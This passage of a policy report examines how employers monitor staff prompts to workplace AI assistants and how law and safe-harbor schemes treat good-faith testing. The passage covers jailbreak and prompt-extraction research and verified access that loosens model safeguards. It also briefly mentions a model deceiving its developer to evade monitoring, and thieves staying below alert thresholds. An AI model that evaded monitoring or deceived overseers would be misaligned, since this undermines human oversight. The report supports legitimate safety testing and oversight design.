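**Consequences.** Bărbulescu was dismissed, the most severe penalty available, and the Romanian courts never considered whether that was proportionate. A warning is easier to justify. The Court also considers whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose. A company that told staff it monitored prompts for data security would struggle to justify a manager using those prompts in a performance review.

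An employer should not be able to read messages unless it has warned employees that it might. Pseudonyms, separate roles for administrators and investigators, and audit logs would help as safeguards, provided the employer leaves them switched on.

The employee must also be able to go to court. On these factors, the accountant would probably lose against an employer that gave clear notice, read only flagged prompts and did no more than warn her. She would have a good case if the company had read everybody's prompts after a vague notice. Even if she won, she might not receive much compensation. Bărbulescu claimed nearly €60,000 in lost wages and €200,000 for other harm, and the Court awarded him nothing for either.

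### Data protection law and works councils

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an employer needs a legal basis for processing prompts, must collect no more data than its purpose requires, and must tell employees what it does with the data. Consent settles many questions in American law, but it is usually a poor legal basis in Europe because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. Companies normally rely instead on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the employee's.

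The company must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Guidelines from European regulators list warning signs, including scoring people, monitoring them systematically and processing data about vulnerable people, which the regulators say can include employees. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, and software that scores employees' prompts has all three of these. The company would have to describe the risks and what it will do about them, and it could include the deterrence of useful testing. The regulation doesn't mention that risk specifically, so a company that thinks only about leaks and hackers may overlook it.

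The GDPR already restricts some of the decisions that California will restrict in 2027. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. An employee could argue that the ruling also covers a risk score if managers simply act on it.

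In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts interpret "designed" to include any technology capable of such monitoring. A works council could therefore insist that only two named people may open flagged prompts, or that the company may not discipline anyone for a test they reported within a day.

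A Hamburg labor court limited this right in 2024. It found that an employer did not need the council's consent under the monitoring rule to let staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. That reasoning would not cover an employer that provides Copilot and logs the prompts.

The UK has no equivalent of the works council's veto, but it kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK's data protection regulator told employers to choose the least intrusive means, explain the monitoring clearly to workers, and carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high. It also advised them to ask workers or their representatives for their views. Workers who are consulted can at least ask whether testing is allowed.

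### Whether prompt-scoring software is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that it classes as *high-risk* to document and test them. Employers must tell workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. One high-risk category covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behavior of people at work.

Software that scores employees' prompts appears to fit the EU's high-risk category for AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, explain that behavior can include "adherence or potential adherence to workplace rules", and give employee risk profiling as the example. The Commission also considers systematic monitoring or evaluation of workers enough to qualify, even if the result doesn't affect their pay or hours.

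But the same draft excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. Microsoft or an employer could argue that this exclusion covers an insider-risk tool because the tool's purpose is to stop data theft. The argument is much stronger for a filter that blocks jailbreaks and alerts the security team than for software that connects to personnel records, ranks individuals and sends cases to an employee investigation. Once a company uses the score to decide whom to discipline, it is hard to argue that protecting assets is the tool's only purpose.

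The software would have few other ways to avoid being classed as high-risk. The AI Act exempts some systems in high-risk categories if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that systems that profile people can't use these exemptions. Having a person make the final decision may not help either, because the Commission treats a decision as the system's if a human formally makes it but relies significantly on the system's output.

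The draft also describes monitoring that would not be high-risk, in which software flags a possible problem only to the worker. The European Commission's example is a courier company whose system detects that a parcel has gone off its route and alerts only the employee in charge. A workplace assistant could similarly warn the accountant that her prompt looked like an attempt to bypass its rules and give her the IT team's address. Nobody would have a record to hold against her, but the company would also learn nothing about the thief.

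A cruder tool, such as Splunk's word-matching rule, could fall outside the AI Act, because the act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. If so, an employer would have fewer duties under the act when using that rule than when using a more accurate trained classifier. The GDPR would still apply to both.

None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide.

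Amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026 also postponed the duties for employment systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market by the start date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an employer that is already scoring prompts might not have to comply even then. For now, the accountant would have to rely on the GDPR and the Bărbulescu factors.

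### Protection for reporting a fault, but not always for finding it

The accountant planned to email IT if the assistant disclosed the salaries. Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. They might stop her employer from punishing her for that email, but the employer could still claim that it was punishing her for the prompt.

In a very similar English case, decided in 2006, a teacher at Bolton School thought its computer network was insecure, broke into it to prove the point and told the headmaster. The school gave him a written warning. He resigned and claimed that it had punished him for whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because the law protected what he disclosed but not the break-in he had carried out to support it.

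California's general whistleblower law has a similar gap, because it covers disclosures but gives the accountant no right to run the test. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The accountant's email could qualify, since an assistant that shows everyone's salary to the whole staff might violate privacy or data security law.

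#### California's frontier AI law

In 2025, California's SB 53 added protections for employees of *frontier developers*, the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The law defines these companies by the amount of computing power they use to train a model. The accountant's employer only uses such a model, so the new protections don't cover her. They might cover someone in a comparable position at Microsoft or OpenAI, and many of the people who are best at finding dangerous faults in AI models work for the companies that develop them.

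According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as the company publishing a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a danger that breaks no law. The institute thinks this group could include everyone who works on information security or be limited to part of a company's safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

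The danger must also carry a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The institute worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't tell whether their concern meets this threshold. It says New York's existing law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person.

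The law does not cover contractors, although the institute notes that AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes some of what testers find. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A tester who discovers deception in such an evaluation therefore has no reportable incident, though she may still be able to report the danger it reveals.

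Where the protection applies, it is strong. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a punishment temporarily must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees". Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally and give the employee who reported monthly updates on what they have done in response.

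Prompt logs could help either side in such a dispute. If the company flagged a tester's prompt on Monday and she reported the fault on Tuesday, it could argue that it was investigating her before she made the report. But if its records show that it flagged forty people for similar prompts that month and disciplined only the one who went to the attorney general, the logs would be strong evidence of retaliation.

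#### Europe's broader protection, and the testers who find nothing

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closer to protecting the test itself. Someone who makes a report covered by the directive is generally not liable for how she got the information, unless getting it was a crime in its own right. The preamble gives the example of an employee who looks at files she doesn't normally use for her work. The directive covers data protection and network security, among other subjects, so if the accountant worked in Germany and the assistant gave her the salary list, she would have a much better defense than the teacher in Bolton.

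That defense depends on what she finds. If the assistant refuses her prompt, she has no breach to report, and whistleblower law offers her little protection. In the hypothetical company where one test in ten finds a serious fault, nine in ten testers would be flagged and have no disclosure to protect them, and no tester could know the outcome beforehand. A law that protects only successful tests may encourage employees to report faults they find by accident, but it is much less likely to encourage them to look for faults.

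### What employers' own rules say about testing

Most employees will never consult these laws and are more likely to go by their company's acceptable-use policy, which sets out what they may do with its equipment and software. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has long offered employers a template for such policies. It prohibits staff from circumventing the security of any account and from accessing data not intended for them, unless this is part of their regular duties. It also bans security scans of the network unless the employee notifies the company first.

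The template was written for networks and is awkward to apply to a chatbot. Scanning a network takes special software, and people who do it usually know they are testing security. Anyone can probe an AI assistant by asking it an improper question. Under a policy like this, the accountant could argue that she circumvented nothing because Copilot refused, while her manager could argue that the attempt was enough. The policy would allow a member of the security team to type the same prompt as part of her duties.

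In a 47-country survey that the University of Melbourne and KPMG conducted around the start of 2025, only about 40% of workers said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The share has probably risen since, but staff may not have read their employer's policy, and it may not mention testing. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2026 amendments to European law weakened employers' duty to make sure staff understand AI well enough, and now require employers only to support staff in learning about it. European trade unions criticized the change.

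Professional guidance is more favorable to testers, within limits. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics that tells members to report signs of risk in a system. They should not access a system or data unless they reasonably believe the owner would authorize it or have a compelling belief that access serves the public good. The accountant could reasonably believe her employer would want to know about the salary folder. The US standards agency NIST, in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, recommends that organizations enable AI testing and give users a way to report problems. Neither document legally prevents an employer from disciplining her.

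#### Lawful monitoring can still deter

An employer can follow all the rules on notice and still discourage useful tests, because the notice itself may start the chilling effect. If the marketing employee's company now tells her, as Bărbulescu requires, that reviewers may read her prompts, she may hesitate before writing the next one. Karpa's survey respondents in Kazakhstan reacted to a similar short reminder. Secret monitoring would deter her less until somebody discovered it, but it would breach European law and could destroy the staff's trust in the company.

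So the legal requirement to monitor openly does not solve the problem by itself, even if employees tend to resent open monitoring less. Michele Molè, an employment law researcher at the University of Groningen, told Scientific American that the law should also require companies that sell monitoring software to explain it to employees directly and adapt it to each workplace.

The laws described here neither require an employer to let its staff test the assistant nor prevent it from doing so. The decision rests almost entirely with whoever writes the AI policy. Adding a sentence that tells staff they may check whether the assistant exposes data it shouldn't would barely change the employer's legal position on monitoring. But it would probably matter more than the GDPR to the accountant, who can't tell whether her manager would thank her or warn her.

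## Whether safe harbors and narrower monitoring can protect legitimate testing

An employer can create a small safe harbor by adding a sentence to its AI policy that allows staff to test the assistant. Longpre and colleagues drafted a much fuller safe harbor in 2024, but they wrote it for companies that develop AI models, so an employer would have to adapt it.

### Two promises for AI companies to make

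The draft has a legal commitment and a technical one. A company that makes the legal commitment agrees not to sue people for good-faith testing. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and agrees not to bring claims against them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works. It also waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues a tester, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. The commitment covers only civil claims because a company can't stop prosecutors from bringing criminal charges.

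A company that has promised not to sue a tester can still lock them out, so the technical commitment protects accounts. Under it, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offers an appeal, and restores accounts it has wrongly restricted.

In return, testers must report faults promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid intentionally accessing other people's data. If a fault exposes such data anyway, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. The accountant might break the rule on data, because she would be asking for her colleagues' salaries on purpose.

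If Microsoft made both commitments, it could no longer sue the accountant or close her account over a good-faith test. Her employer, which promised nothing, could still give her a formal warning or take away her Copilot license, since it pays for the account and decides who uses it. Microsoft also can't give her permission to look in another company's payroll folder.

### Computer-crime and copyright rules

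The US government had already reduced the criminal risk for some testers. In May 2022 it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking law, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* explains. Neither breaking a website's terms of service nor checking sports scores at work is enough by itself for a federal charge. The policy focuses on people who have no right to use a computer at all, or who knowingly enter a part that is closed to them, such as other users' email.

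Someone who gets an assistant to reveal salary files could fit that last description. The accountant would then depend on the research exception, which requires her to test solely in good faith, avoid harming anyone, and use what she learns mainly to make the system or its users safer.

The Justice Department's charging policy has no effect on civil claims (Mondaq, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*). It also refers only to security, which includes checking whether an assistant leaks salaries but may not include checking whether it gives women worse career advice. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*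 (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes a similar gap in Congress's approach, which encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

Researchers also sought protection under copyright law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to allow research on bias in generative AI, and others wanted to widen it to cover research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian agreed.

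Although it refused the exemption, the Copyright Office called the researchers' work valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright. It also thought a jailbreak prompt was unlikely to count as bypassing a digital lock, because nothing in the evidence suggested that an AI system processes it differently from any other prompt. In the office's view, providers hold researchers back through control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. The office also worried that an exemption would imply that testing outside it was illegal. One of its officials, Suzy Wilson, said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

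The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It thought a prompt that extracts a model's hidden instructions does bypass a lock, and it believed researchers who said the law discouraged their work. The Copyright Office found the researchers' statements too vague because nobody had named a project that the law had stopped.

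The office did find evidence of a different deterrent, account suspensions. MasterKey, a study of jailbreaks, left Ernie, the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main tests. The study reported that Ernie worked best in Chinese and that repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions, which made extensive trials infeasible, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment on it instead. This is a rare documented case of account bans reducing the scope of a study. Southen, by contrast, opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him and finished his project.

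Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence for the next round, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

A company can promise not to sue testers without waiting for the government to act. On January 20, HackerOne (2026) published a ready-made safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support testers if a third party brings a claim.

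HackerOne's safe harbor goes beyond conventional security to cover tests of a model's behavior, unintended outputs and attempts to get past safety measures. It also addresses one of Longpre and colleagues' main complaints, that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't make that decision alone and can't withdraw the protection afterward.

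The harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't expand the list of systems that a company invites people to test. It excludes bad-faith research, such as finding a flaw to extort the owner. The commitments HackerOne lists also don't include restoring a suspended account, so the harbor resembles Longpre and colleagues' legal commitment more than their technical one.

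It is unclear which companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement names customers such as Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but only as users of its platform. Companies have to opt in to the AI harbor, while an older one for conventional security research is on by default in new programs. In May 2026, *HackerOne Program Audit*, by the testing-tool maker pwnkit, found the older harbor in 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29%. The AI harbor is newer and opt-in, so it has probably spread less.

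An employer could adopt HackerOne's safe harbor for an AI assistant it controls, but that would do little for the accountant, who is worried about her manager rather than a lawsuit.

### Verified access

Some AI companies also loosen a model's safeguards for approved users. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity work through verified-access programs. Anthropic describes its program in *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026. OpenAI's program, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak.

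| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers | Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers |
| Organizations only | Red Team Access (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25) | Daybreak Red |
| Conditions for individuals | Paid plan, government photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Paid plan, identity check, physical security key, age 18 or over |
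| Data | Anthropic retains data, and people may review automated flags; some organizations are exempt from retention | Approval doesn't include a promise to delete prompts at once; customers must arrange that separately |
| Still off limits | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, anything with stated malicious intent | Systems the user has no permission to test; some requests that look offensive or ambiguous |

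These programs suit professionals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though demand was delaying Red Team decisions. However, Anthropic's program adjusts only its cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help a biologist whose questions keep going to a weaker model. An individual with Daybreak Blue still faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

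Approved users can also lose access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI removed access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process, then apologized and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Its support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check. OpenAI's terms also require business customers to cover third parties' claims over any use that breaks the program's rules, without the usual cap on their liability.

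Anthropic advises companies to give Defense Access to security staff, developers and others who do security work, and no access to "everyone else". That second group includes the accountant, the marketing employee and the scriptwriter. Even if they were approved, their employer's monitoring would still apply to them.

### Whether registration keeps informal testers out

Verified access asks too much of informal testers. The accountant won't order a security key and photograph her passport to check one folder.

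Registration might also deter people who know about it. An applicant gives the company her name and purpose, and often lets it keep a record of what she types afterward. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at an AI company. Registering with that same company may not reassure them. But registration would give written permission to someone who holds back because the rules are vague. None of the research described here measured how common either effect is.

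HackerOne notes that if protection starts only when a tester accepts certain terms, she can't be sure it covers anything she did earlier. It therefore recommends that a safe harbor cover all good-faith research by default, which would suit informal probing much better.

Providers have a strong argument for identity checks. If anyone could loosen a model's cyber safeguards anonymously by claiming to be a researcher, criminals would do it too. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that asking for identity and professional purpose won't prevent all misuse but meaningfully reduces the risk. Longpre and colleagues also rely on registration in their sketch of how a company could protect researchers' accounts. The company would check a flagged account against a list of registered projects and could suspend the account if it wasn't listed.

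This reply is convincing for looser safeguards, but the accountant only needs her employer not to punish her for one prompt. Looser safeguards give a criminal a better tool for attacks, whereas an employee who escapes punishment for a refused prompt gets nothing more out of the assistant, and her employer still has the log. The employer does give up some deterrence, because a thief could also try once without consequences. It already knows who its staff are, so it doesn't need a register to identify them, and it can judge afterward whether someone followed the rules.

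### What an employer can change

An employee may avoid legitimate testing because she fears punishment, dislikes having a record kept on her, thinks nobody in her department does it, or assumes it is somebody else's job. The options below address different causes. Almost none of the evidence comes from employees testing AI tools.

#### A separate test environment

A company could set up a copy of the assistant, fill it with invented files and let anyone try anything on it. This would remove most of the fear of punishment, and if a whole department used the copy for an afternoon, testing would start to look normal. The tests would put no real data at risk, though someone planning to steal data could practice on the copy before trying the real assistant.

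Anthropic and OpenAI already let customers confine loosened access to a separate workspace or project, so a dedicated test environment is practical. The best evidence that one would encourage experiments is Bernstein's factory study, but the curtains in that study kept managers from watching workers, so a test environment that managers monitor closely may have less effect.

A copy wouldn't answer the accountant's question, because the fault she suspects is in the settings of the real folder. The company could put an invented salary list in that folder, with the same access settings as the genuine files, and tell staff they may ask the assistant for it by name. If the assistant shows her the list, she will know the folder is open without having seen anyone's pay.

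#### Advance registration

An employee could send the security team one line saying what she plans to test and when. Microsoft's software has no sign that an employee's intentions are good, and her dated message would provide one. If her prompt raised an alert, a reviewer could check it against her plan, much as Longpre and colleagues suggest for researchers' accounts.

Letting employees register tests in advance weakens security only slightly, because a thief who registered would be telling the security team where to look. The bigger problem is that some tests may never be run, because people may not bother to write in about a passing suspicion. The company could therefore accept messages up to a day after the test, as long as they arrive before anyone has contacted the employee about it.

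Registration mainly reduces the fear of punishment, and someone who dislikes being on record may dislike registering even more than being monitored. Longpre and colleagues predict, but do not show, that registration combined with an appeal that universities or other institutions can vouch for would rule out most malicious users.

#### Pseudonymized review

Microsoft's default pseudonyms should help people who worry about what a manager might learn, and the FAU study supports keeping the data away from managers. But because the pseudonyms can be removed, employees may trust them as little as Karpa's respondents trusted a promise of confidentiality.

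An employer could make the pseudonym harder to remove. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises people who report flaws that it won't give their names to third parties without written permission. Many US airlines record flight data to look for unsafe habits, and commonly let only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, connect a flight to its crew. A works council member could do the same job for flagged prompts.

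Monitoring can also work without people reading most prompts. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*). According to CDO Magazine, it looks for risky patterns across a customer's related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

These designs slow investigators down. If a thief is copying files, the security team can't wait for an absent gatekeeper, so it would need an emergency exception that lets it act first and report afterward.

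#### Alerts only after repeated or harmful conduct

Suppose the company with 10,000 employees and a false-positive rate of 0.1% alerts a reviewer only after three flags on one person in one day. Each employee sends 20 prompts a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent employee gets three or more false flags in a day is about

1,140 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011

where 1,140 is the number of ways to choose three prompts out of 20. Over 250 working days, that comes to about three innocent employees in the whole company, whereas nearly all of them would get at least one flag. The real number would be higher, since false flags tend to fall on the same people.

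The rule would also help the marketing employee, who tried once and stopped. It would not help a careful tester who tries ten wordings in an afternoon, and it could miss a thief who gets what he wants on his first attempt. The company therefore also needs an immediate alert when the assistant discloses protected data. The company would also have to keep logs of single attempts so that investigators could link a refused prompt to later activity, as OpenAI's investigators did in the Takaichi case.

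The threshold would reduce employees' fear of punishment only if they knew about it, but a thief who knew the exact number would stay below it. The company could tell staff that a single refused prompt won't lead to an investigation and keep the exact threshold secret.

#### A person's decision and an appeal

Employees who fear being flagged by mistake need to know that their employer can't discipline them on a classifier's flag alone. California law will guarantee this from July 2027, but a reviewer there could still confirm a flag without asking the employee why she typed the prompt. An employer could require reviewers to ask before any decision. This would weaken security only slightly if the company can still block her access to sensitive files for a day or two while it investigates.

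Employees also fear that being proved right will take too long, and an appeal helps with this. The two employees BT dismissed waited a year to be proved right. Longpre and colleagues suggest that appeals have published criteria, an impartial reviewer and a deadline of perhaps 30 days. At work, the reviewer should at least be someone other than the manager who made the decision. An appeal might reveal something about how the company detects attacks, but the company could show the employee her own prompts and withhold the scoring rules.

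The main evidence for safe harbors and narrower monitoring is indirect. In Thiel and colleagues' experiment, monitoring increased cheating less when participants were treated fairly. This suggests that fair procedures may benefit security as well as testers, although the experiment didn't include an appeal process.

#### A route for reporting findings

Even if the accountant no longer feared looking for a fault, she might still fear reporting one, because reporting it would mean admitting what she had typed. The company could name a person to receive such reports and promise not to discipline employees for tests that they report promptly and that go no further than necessary. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic sets a similar limit for outside researchers, who may do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists.

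If the company also thanks people publicly, with their permission, colleagues will see that accountants do report faults and that their reports matter. A thief could exploit the promise by copying the salary list and filing a report to cover himself. Investigators could still check whether he had saved the list or sent it anywhere, and the promise wouldn't protect him if he had.

### What aviation's reporting system shows

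US aviation has used a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send confidential reports of safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces the rules. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns and sends each reporter a dated receipt.

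The receipt gives a pilot limited immunity. If the FAA learns of her violation from another source, it can still record a finding against her, but it won't fine her or suspend her license. To qualify, she must have filed her report within ten days of the violation or of discovering it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

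The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports, but that doesn't prove that its promise of immunity caused them, because pilots also have their own reasons to want safer flights. Its early history is better evidence of what makes people willing to report. In 1975, the FAA tried to collect the reports itself, also with a promise of immunity, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. The next year it brought in NASA to collect them. This suggests that employees will care who receives their reports as well as what the policy promises. In a company where IT and human resources answer to the same director, staff might find it easier to trust an outside firm or a works council.

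The biggest difference from aviation is that the FAA's immunity excludes deliberate violations. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can qualify, but one who enters it to test whether anyone is monitoring it can't. Employees who test an AI system's limits do so on purpose, so an employer that copied the aviation rule would protect almost none of them. It would have to protect deliberate tests that stay within set limits, and then decide whether a particular employee was testing or stealing. The FAA avoids much of that difficulty by covering only mistakes.

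The FAA's promise also binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline its own pilot, just as the accountant's employer could ignore a promise from Microsoft. Under a separate arrangement, the Aviation Safety Action Program, participating airlines agree with the FAA, and usually with a union, on how to handle employees' reports. A committee of their representatives reviews each report and generally recommends training or other corrections instead of punishment. This program too excludes intentional disregard for safety. It is the closer model for an employer because the company that could punish the employee is one of the parties making the promise.

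Pilots also report things that have already gone wrong, whereas most tests of an AI assistant end in a refusal. The marketing employee saw nothing worth reporting and forgot her prompt the same afternoon, so she would miss a ten-day reporting deadline. A rule that one refused prompt is not a disciplinary matter, whether or not anyone reports it, would help her more.
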